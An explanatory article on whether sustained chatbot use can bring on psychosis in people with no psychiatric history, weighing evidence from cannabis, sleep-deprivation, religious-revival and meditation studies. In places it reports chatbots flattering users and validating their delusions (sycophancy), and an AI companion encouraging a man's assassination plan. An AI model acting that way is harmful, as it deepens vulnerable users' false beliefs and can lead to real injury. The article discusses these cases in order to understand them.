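# Can sustained chatbot use precipitate psychosis in people with no psychiatric history?

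## Psychosis, first episodes and what counts as no psychiatric history

AI-associated psychosis is psychosis that begins or worsens alongside heavy use of an AI chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It is not a diagnosis. The more popular term, "AI psychosis", spread in 2025, when newspapers began to describe people who had talked to a chatbot for weeks, sometimes for most of the day, and had come to believe that it was conscious or that they had uncovered a hidden truth about the world. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) prefer "AI-associated psychosis" because it means only that the psychosis and the chatbot use occurred together. Some of the people described had been ill before, but others had no known history of mental illness, and their cases raise the question of whether a chatbot can bring on psychosis in someone who was well.

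The question is hard mainly because chatbot use is common at the ages when first episodes of psychosis usually occur, between the late teens and the early thirties. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025. Among that many people, some will fall ill during a period of heavy chatbot use even if the chatbot contributes nothing, just as some fall ill during exams. Heavy users who are becoming deluded will probably also talk to the chatbot about their delusions, whatever the cause. We would therefore expect to see individual cases of psychosis after heavy use whether or not chatbots can cause it.

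### Psychosis and the illnesses behind it

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Its main signs are delusions, hallucinations (hearing or seeing things that are not there) and disorganised thought, which usually shows up as speech that others cannot follow. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) points out that any one of these can be enough to count as psychosis under the DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The term describes symptoms that, like fever, can come from many different conditions.

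A delusion is a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence and that the person's culture does not share. Someone who spends a week convinced, with a chatbot's encouragement, that they have found a new branch of mathematics, but drops the idea once a mathematician explains the mistake, is not deluded. Psychiatrists use the term "overvalued idea" for something between an ordinary belief and a delusion, held deeply and out of proportion to the evidence. A psychiatry resident proposed the term for chatbot cases in a discussion of *Folie a Machine* on the web forum LessWrong. Long conversations in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together are often called delusional spirals. Many of them may involve overvalued ideas and never amount to psychosis.

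Mania is a sustained state of elevated or irritable mood and increased energy. People with mania sleep less, talk fast, jump between ideas and make big plans. When it is severe, they may also have delusions, often about their own importance or powers.

A first episode is the first time a person has psychotic symptoms that meet the threshold for diagnosis. The illness often begins earlier, with a prodrome of weeks to years in which the person has milder symptoms and functions less well. They may withdraw from friends, grow suspicious, sleep badly and do worse at work. Relatives tend to recognise the prodrome only in hindsight, so the date of an apparently sudden onset is usually less certain than it seems.

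Several illnesses can lie behind a first episode, and often only time can tell them apart, because duration is part of their definition.

| Diagnosis | Typical picture | Duration | Usual outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief psychotic disorder | Sudden delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech | One day to one month | Full return to earlier functioning, by definition; some people relapse or later receive a different diagnosis |
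| Mania with psychotic features | Delusions or hallucinations within a manic episode | At least a week, or less if the person needs hospital care | The episode usually clears, but most people have further episodes of mania or depression |
| Schizophrenia | Several kinds of symptom together, with a fall in functioning | At least six months, counting milder phases | Varies widely; many people need long-term treatment |
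| Delusional disorder | Delusions with little else | At least one month | Daily life often holds up outside the delusion, which can last for years |
| Substance-induced psychosis | Delusions or hallucinations during or soon after intoxication or withdrawal | Usually days to weeks | Usually clears after the drug does; some people go on to a lasting illness |

The months after an episode give some evidence about whether chatbot use triggered it. A person who recovers within weeks and stays well looks more like someone in whom a passing exposure triggered psychosis, while a person who keeps declining for a year looks more like someone whose illness was already developing. Neither course proves anything by itself, since brief psychoses also happened before chatbots existed. But a case description that stops at discharge from hospital leaves out much of this evidence.

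### Vulnerability and triggers

A few people become psychotic after losing a parent, going without sleep or smoking cannabis (the most closely studied trigger), but most do not. The usual explanation is the stress-vulnerability model, which Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed in 1977. In this model, everyone has some degree of vulnerability, which may come from genes, brain development, early trauma or habits of thought. An episode begins when stress exceeds what the person can adapt to, so a highly vulnerable person may fall ill after a stressful month, while a less vulnerable person may live through a war without an episode.

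Hudon and Stip treat the chatbot as a new source of stress in this model. It is available all night, it responds to emotion, and it can replace friends who might have disagreed. Stress in this sense can be pleasant. A user who is awake at four in the morning, thrilled by what seems to be a great discovery, is still losing sleep, and sleep loss is one of the better-known triggers of both mania and psychosis.

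The model predicts that the same exposure will do nothing to most people and seriously harm a few, so millions of unharmed users are not evidence that chatbots harm nobody. The model can't be tested on one patient after the event, because it can explain either outcome by assuming the patient was vulnerable or resilient enough. It can be tested only in groups. Hudon and Stip suggest measuring hours of use, night-time use and emotional involvement, then checking whether these are associated with more symptoms in people who have a history of trauma, poor sleep or schizotypy (a lasting tendency towards odd beliefs and perceptions) than in people who do not.

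Clinicians distinguish three kinds of causes of an episode. Predisposing causes make the person vulnerable, perhaps years beforehand. Precipitating causes, or precipitants, bring the episode on at a particular time, and perpetuating causes keep it going. Suppose a student who has an uncle with schizophrenia stops sleeping before his finals, then spends a fortnight with a chatbot that agrees he is under surveillance. The chatbot perpetuates a psychosis that exam stress precipitated. If the chatbot had instead kept him awake and introduced the idea of surveillance, it would be the precipitant. A transcript in which a chatbot agrees with an obviously deluded user is good evidence of perpetuation, but showing precipitation requires a record from before the belief took hold.

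Even "precipitant" can mean two different things. In someone already developing schizophrenia, a month of sleepless chatting might bring the first episode forward by several months. In someone else, it might cause an episode that would otherwise never have happened. The second claim is much stronger and much harder to establish.

### Why the order of events does not settle the cause

A confounder is a third factor that is associated with the exposure and also causes the illness, which can make the exposure look like a cause. Bereavement can lead a person to seek comfort from a chatbot and can also contribute to psychosis. Drug use is another obvious candidate. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, described a patient whose chatbot supported his delusions, but they attributed his psychosis to the substances he had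 taken.

Sleep loss is harder to interpret because its role depends on what caused it. If a person was already sleeping badly and turned to the chatbot at night for that reason, sleep loss is a confounder and weakens the evidence that the chatbot caused the psychosis. If the chatbot kept the person up, sleep loss is part of how chatbot use led to the illness, so it doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause. Reports of psychosis after all-night sessions seldom contain enough detail to distinguish the two.

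There is good reason to take seriously the possibility of reverse causation, in which emerging illness causes the heavy chatbot use. People in the early stages of a first episode often type questions about their delusional perceptions into search engines, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. Many people now ask chatbots what they used to ask search engines. Someone in a prodrome who has stopped seeing friends may find a chatbot the easiest company available. Someone entering mania sleeps little and wants to talk at all hours. In each of these cases, the use recorded in chat logs would rise steeply before the diagnosis, as it would if the chatbot had caused the illness.

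Another problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person, over the same months, without the chatbot. Patients and their doctors can form an opinion, sometimes a well-founded one, but they can't confirm it. The standard remedy is to compare groups of similar people who differ in their exposure, but for chatbots the comparison group is mostly absent. Au Yeung and colleagues note that figures are lacking on the many people who use chatbots intensively and come to no apparent harm, while the dramatic cases reach journalists and medical journals.

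### Four meanings of "no psychiatric history"

Reports that a person had "no psychiatric history" can mean at least four things, and writers on the subject often slide between them.

In its least demanding sense, "no psychiatric history" means that the person had never been psychotic. They may still have had other psychiatric conditions. If a woman who takes medication for depression and attention deficit disorder becomes psychotic for the first time, a headline can correctly call her case "new-onset", but many readers will picture someone who had been in perfect mental health.

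A stricter meaning is that the person had no earlier diagnosis or treatment of any kind. Medical records can confirm this, within limits, but they show contact with doctors rather than health. A young man who had two bad years at university and never sought help would have no psychiatric record.

"No psychiatric history" may also mean that no close relative has had a psychotic or other severe mental illness. Clinicians can ask about this, though families forget, hide and misdescribe such illnesses, and journalists may not ask at all. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who specialises in psychosis, gives this as a reason for caution about press accounts. The absence of a family history is also less reassuring than it sounds, since most people who develop schizophrenia have no parent or sibling with the disorder.

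In the strictest sense, "no psychiatric history" means that the person had no latent vulnerability, that is, nothing in their genes, development or temperament that raised their risk. The phrase "a perfectly healthy person" suggests this, but no one can check it, because no blood test or brain scan can rule vulnerability out. A blank psychiatric record is also weaker evidence of low vulnerability at 22 than at 55, because a 55-year-old has lived through the years of highest risk and a 22-year-old has only just entered them. On the stress-vulnerability model, everyone has some vulnerability, so perhaps no real person could meet this standard.

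In *Chatbot psychosis*, an editorial in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, Kumari and Otermans (2026) accept that there are anecdotal reports of people "without any known history" of psychotic or other mental disorders. They also think it highly likely that loneliness, low self-esteem and stress make some users more susceptible, and that a lasting tendency to paranoid thinking may contribute. These claims are compatible, because a person with no recorded history can still be susceptible. The computer scientist Stevie Chancellor made a similar point in *Scientific American*'s *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, saying that AI can start the downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make a person prone to delusions.

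If that is right, evidence can answer only a narrower question than the one people usually ask. Researchers can find out whether chatbots precipitate psychosis in people with no earlier psychosis, no earlier diagnosis and no affected relatives, but not whether those people were vulnerable all along.

### Østergaard's hypothesis

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the idea in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial, "Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?". He had been trying out ChatGPT and had a gut feeling that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, he later told Aarhus University (*Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*). As Dolan (2025) summarises his argument in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, talking to something that seems alive while knowing that it is a machine creates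 cognitive dissonance, which might set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially if the chatbot goes along with far-fetched ideas. Østergaard had no verified cases, so he made some up to show clinicians what to look for. One imaginary patient believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot, and another believed they had worked out with its help how to save the planet from climate change.

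By August 2025, when he published a second editorial on the subject, users, relatives and journalists had been writing to him about episodes much like the invented ones. Monthly views of the 2023 piece had risen from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. He now focused mainly on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of the truth. Sycophancy arises at least partly because companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate answers higher when they match what they already believe.

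Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was personally "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but added that his opinion was uninteresting until someone had tested it. The original hypothesis was modest, and the paper's title asks about individuals *prone* to psychosis. The further claim that a chatbot could precipitate psychosis in people with no sign of proneness came largely from the cases that followed.

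### The dispute over the name

Many clinicians dislike the term "AI psychosis", for reasons that are partly about symptoms and partly about causes.

Critics of the term "AI psychosis" object that most of the reported cases involve delusions and little else. James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told WIRED that "psychosis is a misnomer" and that "AI delusional disorder" would be better (Hart, 2025, *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All*). *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) also calls the term a misnomer. Scientific American reported that Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's, and his team reviewed press cases and found clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought. Au Yeung and colleagues, including Morrin, later compared the reported cases with the full list of psychotic symptoms and found a similar pattern. Hallucinations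 were rare and tended to appear in people who had also gone without sleep. Users had moved their social life to the chatbot, whereas people with schizophrenia often lose interest in company. They had also willingly handed the chatbot their decisions, without feeling that an outside force controlled them.

The observation is useful, but "misnomer" is too strong. A delusion alone can be enough for psychosis under the DSM-5-TR, and delusional disorder is in the manual's chapter on psychotic disorders. MacCabe and others have shown that these cases do not look like schizophrenia. This matters for the causal question, because it is easier to imagine a conversation leading to a delusion with few other symptoms than to hallucinated voices or disorganized speech. The pattern could also simply reflect which people are well enough to keep up a long written exchange.

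Some of the cases may be mania. *Emotion Contagion Through Interaction With Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Østergaard, 2025) argues that reporters concentrated on the delusions and may have passed over elated mood, racing thoughts and lack of sleep. If so, the relevant history would include earlier depressions, earlier spells of unusual energy and relatives with bipolar disorder. A patient who had never been psychotic might still have had a mood disorder for years.

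The objection about causes is that "AI psychosis", and still more "AI-induced psychosis", implies that the AI caused the psychosis, which is the point at issue. Au Yeung and colleagues add that psychiatrists can already describe these cases without a new term. A clinician can record chatbot use as a precipitating or perpetuating factor, and some episodes would fit acute and transient psychotic disorder, the World Health Organization's near-equivalent of brief psychotic disorder. They also see advantages in a recognised label, because doctors would be more likely to ask about chatbots, researchers could agree on what to count, and regulators could collect reports of harm as they do for medicines. They leave open whether to adopt one. The popular term is now also used for unhealthy attachment, ordinary overuse and jokes, so any count based on it is close to meaningless.

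### Catalyst, amplifier, coauthor, object

*Beyond Artificial Intelligence Psychosis* (Flathers, Roux and Torous, 2026) proposes sorting the cases by which of four roles the chatbot played, instead of treating them as one phenomenon. As a catalyst, the chatbot precipitates new symptoms in a previously healthy person. As an amplifier, it worsens existing psychiatric symptoms. As a coauthor, it helps the user develop a harmful story. As an object, it becomes what the delusion is about.

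In *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, Lehrer matches each role to a case that Flathers and colleagues mention. The catalyst case is a father with no psychiatric history whose question about pi grew into more than 300 hours of conversation and a belief in formulas that could alter reality. The amplifier case is an Australian woman whose early psychotic symptoms got worse when a chatbot validated them. The coauthor case is a man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow after his AI companion had encouraged his assassination plan. The object case is a Florida man who grieved for a ChatGPT persona when he lost access to it, before a fatal encounter with the police.

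The four roles can overlap. Catalyst and amplifier concern the person's state before the chatbot had any effect, whereas coauthor and object concern the chatbot's part in the delusion, so one chatbot can be catalyst, coauthor and object in the same case. A transcript may show extensive coauthorship without showing whether the chatbot was a catalyst or an amplifier. Torous gives the example of a person developing schizophrenia who comes to think that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The chatbot is the object of the delusion, and taking it away would probably not stop the illness. He considers the catalyst role possible but very rare, and very hard to prove from press reports.

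How rare such cases are depends on what "no psychiatric history" means, and the phrase covers at least three standards. Flathers and colleagues write of "previously healthy individuals". In the Harvard Gazette interview, a catalyst acts on a person with no previous history of psychotic illness, and a little later on a person who "was not likely to develop the illness". The woman with treated depression who becomes deluded for the first time would be a catalyst case if only earlier psychosis counts as history, and probably an amplifier case if she must have been healthy. If she must have been unlikely ever to develop psychosis, nobody can say which she is.

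## What studies of other triggers show about first episodes

Comparing chatbots with triggers that researchers have studied for longer makes it easier to judge whether chatbot use can precipitate psychosis. Cannabis is the most instructive, because psychiatrists came to accept it as a contributing cause without the decisive experiment, which would have meant giving the drug to thousands of teenagers for years. Researchers did run something like that experiment for sleep loss, when they kept healthy volunteers awake for days. They have studied religious revivals and meditation retreats far less, but these are the triggers most like conversation, because they involve no drug and affect people through ideas, company and routine.

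### Cannabis

The newest large cohort study of cannabis, *Adolescent Cannabis Use and Risk of Psychotic, Bipolar, Depressive, and Anxiety Disorders* (2026), follows 463,396 people who answered questions about cannabis between the ages of 13 and 17 to see who later became ill. Those who reported using it in the past year were more likely to develop a psychotic disorder by age 26. They were also more likely to develop bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety. Cannabis might contribute to all four, or it might be more common among teenagers who were already at higher risk of mental illness.

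Much of the detail comes from an older case-control study, which starts with people who are already ill and asks about their past. *The contribution of cannabis use to variation in the incidence of psychotic disorder* (Di Forti, Quattrone and colleagues, 2019) compared 901 patients in a first episode of psychosis with 1,237 people from the same areas, at ten sites in Europe and one in Brazil. The researchers excluded anyone whose symptoms came from acute intoxication, and they did not mention cannabis in the recruitment leaflets so that the topic would not attract or prime participants. They found that 29.5% of the patients had used cannabis daily at some time, compared with 6.8% of the comparison group.

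The study's main result is an odds ratio, which is the odds of psychosis among cannabis users divided by the odds among people who have never used cannabis. The odds ratio for daily use was 3.2. Because psychosis is rare, this means that daily users were about 3.2 times as likely to develop it as people who had never used cannabis. The odds ratio was 4.8 for daily use of high-potency cannabis, which has at least 10% THC (the main intoxicating compound), and 2.2 for daily use of weaker kinds.

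These figures are much lower than the raw ones. The patients were also more likely to smoke heavily, to be out of work and to have left school without qualifications. Nearly 22% had tried stimulants, against 12% of the comparison group, and stimulants such as amphetamine can themselves bring on psychosis. When Di Forti and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the odds ratio for daily use fell from 6.2 to 3.2. For current cannabis use of any amount, it fell from 2.7 to 1.1, which is almost no increase in the odds. A raw comparison of heavy chatbot users with everyone else would probably exaggerate the risk in the same way.

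If cannabis causes psychosis, more of it should do more harm, and on the whole this is what studies find. In *Affective Instability and Regular Cannabis Use During Adolescence and Subsequent Risk* (2026), which followed a group of people from birth, the odds ratio for a psychotic disorder at 24 was 1.96 for occasional users and 3.13 for regular ones. The second figure is shaky, because fewer than five of the 69 regular users developed a disorder. A 2024 review, *Cannabis, cannabinoids and health*, found no raised risk below weekly use, apart from acute reactions to strong doses, so it is unclear whether occasional use matters at all. Potency seems to matter more. *Incident psychotic experiences following self-reported use of high-potency cannabis* found that 10.1% of teenagers who used strong cannabis went on to report new psychotic experiences, against 4.5% of those who used weaker kinds.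 (Most such experiences are mild and never amount to an illness.)

*Adverse effects of heavy cannabis use* reports a meta-analysis in which psychosis began about three years earlier in cannabis users than in people who had never used, and another study in which it began six years earlier in daily users of strong cannabis. Part of the gap may exist only because young people use more cannabis. If the rest is a real effect of the drug, at least some users may be having an episode early that they would have had anyway, which is the weaker of the two senses of "precipitant". The risk may also depend on the age at which people use cannabis. *Cannabis, psychosis, and violence* describes a Canadian study of 11,363 young people that found an elevenfold risk for use between 12 and 19 and no association between 20 and 33.

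#### Reverse causation and shared genes

Sceptics had two good objections to the claim that cannabis causes psychosis. People in the early stages of psychosis might take cannabis to calm themselves, so the psychosis would be leading to the cannabis use. Or some people might inherit both a liking for cannabis and a risk of psychosis, with neither causing the other.

The evidence for some reverse causation is fairly strong. Much of it comes from Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited gene variants to test cause and effect. Falling ill can't change a person's genes, so if variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia also make people likelier to start using cannabis, the liability to illness is probably driving the use. *Using Mendelian randomization analysis to better understand the relationship*, a systematic review, found better evidence that liability to schizophrenia leads to cannabis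 use than that cannabis use leads to schizophrenia. The review called this result tentative, because geneticists know many more variants for schizophrenia than for cannabis use, and because the studies measured whether people had ever used cannabis, not how often. If the danger lies in daily use, a study of first use could easily miss it. *The genetic aetiology of cannabis use* interprets much the same evidence as pointing to effects in both directions.

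Cannabis use and schizophrenia have a moderate genetic overlap. *Cross-ancestry genetic investigation of schizophrenia, cannabis use disorder, and tobacco smoking* cites a genetic correlation with schizophrenia of 0.25 for cannabis use and 0.37 for cannabis use disorder (problematic or dependent use), where 1 would mean complete overlap. *The impact of schizophrenia genetic load and heavy cannabis use* tested whether this overlap could explain the association between cannabis and psychosis by adjusting for each person's polygenic score, which adds up the known variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia. Heavy cannabis use was still associated with psychosis after the adjustment. The scores capture only part of inherited risk, so this is good but incomplete evidence against a genetic explanation.

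Other designs help with reverse causation. *Cannabis and tobacco co-use predicts psychosis in clinical high risk cohorts* (2026) followed 734 people who already had early symptoms, and found that those who used cannabis heavily and smoked a little tobacco were almost three times as likely to become psychotic as those who used neither. Since everyone had early symptoms, those symptoms alone can't explain the difference, though the heavy users may have been sicker in ways that nobody measured. Experimenters have also given people THC in the laboratory, where it worsens psychotic symptoms in patients with schizophrenia. *Assessing rates and predictors of cannabis-associated psychotic symptoms* (Schoeler, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 162 studies, combining such experiments with observational and medical research. Because experimenters choose the dose, the laboratory experiments rule out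 reverse causation, but only for symptoms that last hours.

#### From individual risk to the number of cases

If cannabis causes psychosis, places with more heavy use should have more psychosis. Across their sites, Di Forti and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between the rate of first episodes and the share of the local comparison group who used cannabis daily. London, where 11.7% of that group used it daily, had 45.7 new cases a year per 100,000 people, compared with 21 in Bologna, where fewer than 5% did. But the two cities differ in many other ways, and a correlation across about ten places is weak evidence by itself.

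The study also estimated that about 20% of first episodes across the sites would not have happened without daily cannabis use. Calculating this figure, called the attributable fraction, requires assuming that the association is causal. *Association between cannabis use disorder and schizophrenia stronger in young males*, which draws on registers of 6.9 million Danes, reports that the fraction of schizophrenia attributable to cannabis use disorder had risen to 15% in men by 2021, but only to about 4% in women. *Changes in Incident Schizophrenia Diagnoses Associated With Cannabis Use Disorder* (2025) reports that the fraction in Canada rose from 3.7% to 10.3% after legalisation. The fraction can rise just because more people have the exposure, including patients who would have fallen ill regardless, so a rise doesn't show that there were more patients.

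No single study settled whether cannabis can cause psychosis. Researchers answered each objection with a different kind of evidence, and the 2024 review still concludes only that the association may be causal "in part". Even if the association is entirely causal, a daily user of strong cannabis in London would have had an annual risk of a first episode well below 1%, which fits the stress-vulnerability model.

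### Sleep loss

Ethical rules now forbid keeping volunteers awake for more than about two days, so most of what researchers know about longer sleep loss comes from twentieth-century studies. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) reviews 21 studies in which a total of 760 healthy participants stayed awake for one to eleven nights. Most were men, many of them soldiers or students. Researchers usually worked in shifts to keep them awake, playing cards with them and walking them about when they began to nod off.

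The symptoms came in much the same order from study to study.

| Time awake | What typically appeared |
|---|---|
| 24 to 48 hours | Anxiety, irritability, distorted vision, a sense of unreality, losing track of time |
| 48 to 90 hours | Complex hallucinations and disordered thinking |
| After 72 hours | Delusions |
| About the fifth day | A state resembling acute psychosis, with persistent hallucinations, firm delusions and aggression |

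At first the volunteers doubted what they saw. As the experiences continued, the volunteers came to accept them as real and then developed delusional explanations. One man felt responsible for the conflict between Egypt and Israel and thought a secret agent in Florida wanted him back at the Suez Canal. Another believed the other participants were planning to stab him with a penknife.

Not everyone reacted this way. In the largest study, only 11% of 350 soldiers had perceptual disturbances after 112 hours, though in several small studies every participant did. Sleep usually cured the symptoms. In seven studies participants recovered fully, sometimes after a single night, but in five others some remained confused, manic or deluded for days or weeks. Two of these people turned out to have a history of mental illness. A few may therefore have gone from a psychosis induced by sleep loss into a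 natural one, but follow-up was too patchy to tell.

These experiments show that lost sleep can cause psychotic symptoms in people who were well, since the researchers decided who would stay awake. They are a poor guide to what happens when someone sleeps four hours a night for a month. *Towards an Integrative Account of Potential Mechanisms* (2025) describes the closest experiment, by Reeve and colleagues. Healthy volunteers had more hallucinatory experiences after three nights of four hours' sleep each than after normal nights, and stress accounted for 43% of the link. The same review cites a survey of the general population in which people with insomnia were more likely to have begun hearing voices 18 months later.

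Outside the laboratory, it is harder to establish whether sleep loss causes psychosis or results from it. In *Sleep Disturbances, Psychosis Symptoms, and Suicidal Ideation in First Episode Psychosis* (2026), every patient interviewed described worsening sleep loss before the first episode, in most cases ending in several days without any sleep. Some also said that their voices interfered with their sleep. *Sleep and circadian difficulties in schizophrenia* (2025) cites a study in which 80% of 60 patients with early psychosis had a sleep disorder, though their illness could explain much of that. *Associations between disturbed sleep and attenuated psychotic experiences* found no day-to-day link between bad nights and hallucinations in people at high risk of psychosis. The researchers think their participants may have slept too well for an effect to appear. That is plausible, but it also suggests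 that ordinary poor sleep has little effect.

The symptoms in AI-associated cases also differ from those of sleep deprivation. Nearly all the deprivation studies reported visual disturbances, and delusions came last, whereas Au Yeung and colleagues found prominent delusions and few hallucinations in AI-associated cases. Sleep loss may have made these users less resistant to a strange idea, but it probably did not cause all their symptoms.

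### Childbirth and other life events

Childbirth is the clearest example of a trigger with a known date. About one or two in every thousand women who give birth develop a psychosis soon afterwards, usually within two weeks, and some of them have never been ill before. The evidence avoids the problem of reverse causation, because a psychosis that emerges around the birth cannot have caused the conception nine months earlier. Evidence about chatbot use does not avoid it, because an emerging psychosis could lead someone to use a chatbot more.

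Most stressful events fall between the two. A parent's death happens on a known date and is not caused by the child's mental state, but a divorce or a lost job may be an early result of the illness. In the study by Di Forti and colleagues, 18.8% of patients had been unemployed a year before, compared with 7.7% of the comparison group. Unemployment may have made some of them ill, while others may have lost their jobs because they were already in a prodrome.

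Childhood trauma and migration also raise the risk of psychosis, but they act over years, so they fit better among predisposing causes than among triggers. One explanation for migration's effect, the social defeat hypothesis, is that being an outsider for a long time, with discrimination and little support, makes people more vulnerable. Social isolation is harder to classify because it can build up over a lifetime or begin within a month, and it can itself be part of the prodrome.

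### The Welsh revival of 1904–05

A religious revival swept through North Wales in late November 1904 and had subsided by the next summer. Preachers called on people to stand up in packed meetings and testify that God had chosen them. The superintendent of the asylum at Denbigh reported an exceptional number of patients with "religious mania". In *Religion and psychosis*, Linden, Harris and colleagues (2009) checked his report against the asylum's records.

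The researchers had nearly ideal conditions because the asylum was the only one in the area, the population barely changed between the 1901 and 1911 censuses, and the records let them trace patients' later admissions over decades. They gave each patient a modern diagnosis. A second psychiatrist, who did not know the hypothesis and saw notes without any mention of the revival, agreed in 92% of the cases he checked.

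Admissions for brief polymorphic psychosis, a short illness with rapidly changing symptoms and moods, rose from 2.3 per 100,000 people a year in ordinary years to 7.4 in the two revival years. Among men, the rate rose from 0.65 to 9.15. The overall rates work out at about 24 admissions during the revival, compared with seven or eight in two ordinary years. The excess of 16 or 17 is close to the 19 brief psychoses that the case notes connected with a revival meeting. Six of those 19 patients entered the asylum on the day of the meeting and the rest within days.

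Linden and colleagues found no significant rise in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or depression, and concluded that the revival had brought on short episodes without starting lasting illness. The schizophrenia data are less reassuring, because the rate of first episodes rose from 7.8 to 10.1 per 100,000, which means seven or eight extra patients over two years. Seven schizophrenia admissions were connected with the revival in the notes. This may be a coincidence, but in such a small population a modest real rise would be very hard to tell from chance.

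The revival is still the best evidence that ideas and social contact can precipitate psychosis, because there is a count of how many people fell ill in the same place in ordinary years, which collections of cases always lack. But it doesn't show the effect of conversation alone, since people at the meetings were in excited crowds and many had probably slept badly. The study also counted only patients admitted to the asylum, and families may have been quicker to send a relative there once newspapers and doctors were talking about religious mania.

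### How often brief episodes turn into lasting illness

The Denbigh asylum admitted 39 patients with brief polymorphic psychosis between 1902 and 1907, and 31 of them were never readmitted. Of the 19 revival cases, 17 had no later admission. The nine women who fell ill after childbirth or miscarriage and the seven patients who had lost, or feared losing, a relative did about as well. These figures make the outcomes look somewhat better than they were, since five of the 39 died in the asylum of physical illness and another killed himself.

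Modern patients with brief psychoses have done worse. Linden and colleagues cite a Danish follow-up of 51 people in which 48% had a different diagnosis within a year (15% schizophrenia, 28% a mood disorder). In a larger Danish study, only 39% kept the original diagnosis over six years. In a third study, restricted to polymorphic psychoses without symptoms of schizophrenia, 73% kept it for three years. Linden and colleagues suggest that episodes that follow a clear stress may have a better outlook than the rest. That is possible, but their own numbers are small and readmission is a crude measure of relapse.

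Psychoses that follow cannabis use mostly clear within days, but in *Cannabis and psychosis*, Bramness (2026) treats them as an important warning sign because some of these patients later develop schizophrenia. It is still disputed whether cannabis caused the later illness or only revealed it early. The same doubt would apply to a person who became deluded after weeks of using a chatbot and then recovered in hospital. Based on the Danish figures, such a patient might have as much as a one in two chance of receiving a different and often more serious diagnosis within a few years.

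### Meditation retreats

A meditation retreat resembles heavy chatbot use in that it lasts for days or weeks, fills most waking hours, cuts people off from friends, and gives them ideas about hidden truths and the nature of the self. A retreat is usually silent, though, while a chatbot replies to every message.

In *Meditation-induced psychosis*, Sharma, Mahapatra and Gupta (2019) found only 28 published cases. Fourteen of the patients had an acute psychosis and seven had schizophrenia. Half had another precipitating factor, such as insomnia, lack of food, drug use or an earlier mental illness. Sharma told *Popular Science* that meditation and psychosis might sometimes coincide by chance. No one can say how often this happens without knowing how many people go on retreats and stay well.

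The evidence is better when the same person becomes psychotic again after repeating the trigger. *Meditation-Induced Psychosis* (Joshi, Manandhar and Sharma, 2021) describes a 33-year-old man in Nepal with no family history of mental illness. He first became psychotic after a ten-day meditation retreat, recovered within a month on medication, and then stayed well without treatment for nine years. Thinking that it could do no harm after so long, he went on a second retreat of the same kind. He meditated in silence for about 18 hours a day, ate once a day and slept four or five hours a night. On the sixteenth day he began to say that people were watching him and wanted to hurt him.

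Two episodes in nine years, both during or just after a retreat, are hard to attribute to chance, but they can't show which part of a retreat was responsible. The man also had a psychiatric history by the second episode, and another kind of severe stress might have had the same effect. Joshi and colleagues rated the link "possible" on a scale for judging whether a drug has caused a side effect.

*I was trying to save the world* (Solomonova, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with Western Buddhists, describes a second case, a woman with no psychiatric history, though she had been sexually abused. Five days into her first retreat, she had a frightening experience of dissolving and began to think that the teacher had something special to tell her. When she asked him whether she was going crazy, he advised her to keep meditating. On the way home she found personal messages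 in road signs, and three days later she was in hospital, where she improved after sedation and 16 hours of sleep. Three weeks later she felt a need to restart the experience, resumed meditating and became psychotic again within about three days. Relapse so soon after an episode is common for other reasons, so her case is weaker evidence than the Nepalese man's.

Sleep was probably involved in both cases, but the ideas came at least partly from the setting. Another man whom Solomonova and colleagues interviewed heard a recorded talk in which the teacher mentioned a tree. He took this as an instruction to sit under one and suffer as the Buddha had, and his parents later found him doing so at home. He had no history of mental illness and never took medication, and the ideas faded over six months.

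### How many of these people had no psychiatric history?

The proportion of people with no psychiatric history varies widely between studies. Linden and colleagues cite a study of 1,200 tourists who became psychotic in Jerusalem over 13 years, often believing they had a religious mission. Only 42 of them (3.5%) had no earlier mental problems. Solomonova and colleagues recruited 68 meditators who had run into difficulties, 33 of whom reported ideas resembling delusions. Of those 33, 23 had no psychiatric history, about the same proportion as among the other 35. *Meditation as a Therapy or a Threat* (2024) reports a series of seven patients who fell ill after meditating, six of whom had no psychiatric history.

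The Jerusalem figure comes from patients who needed psychiatric help, while the Buddhists were volunteers, many of them with mild or passing symptoms. Case series favour striking stories, and psychosis is more striking in a person with no psychiatric history. If AI-associated psychosis resembles the Jerusalem cases, people with no history at all are a small minority who have received disproportionate attention from journalists and medical journals.

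Even careful writers can use "previously healthy" loosely. *Psychosis Triggered by Intensive Meditation* (Galvao de Oliveira, 2025) calls a 31-year-old woman "a previously healthy individual" but mentions a few lines later that she had had a drug-induced psychosis six years before.

### Lost sleep and isolation as routes for chatbots

Heavy chatbot use could contribute to a first episode through effects that are not specific to chatbots. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, name lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. Hudon and Stip compare the withdrawal with *hikikomori*, a long voluntary retreat from society into private space. Both could occur even if the chatbot did not flatter the user or converse very well, and an all-night video game could have the same effect.

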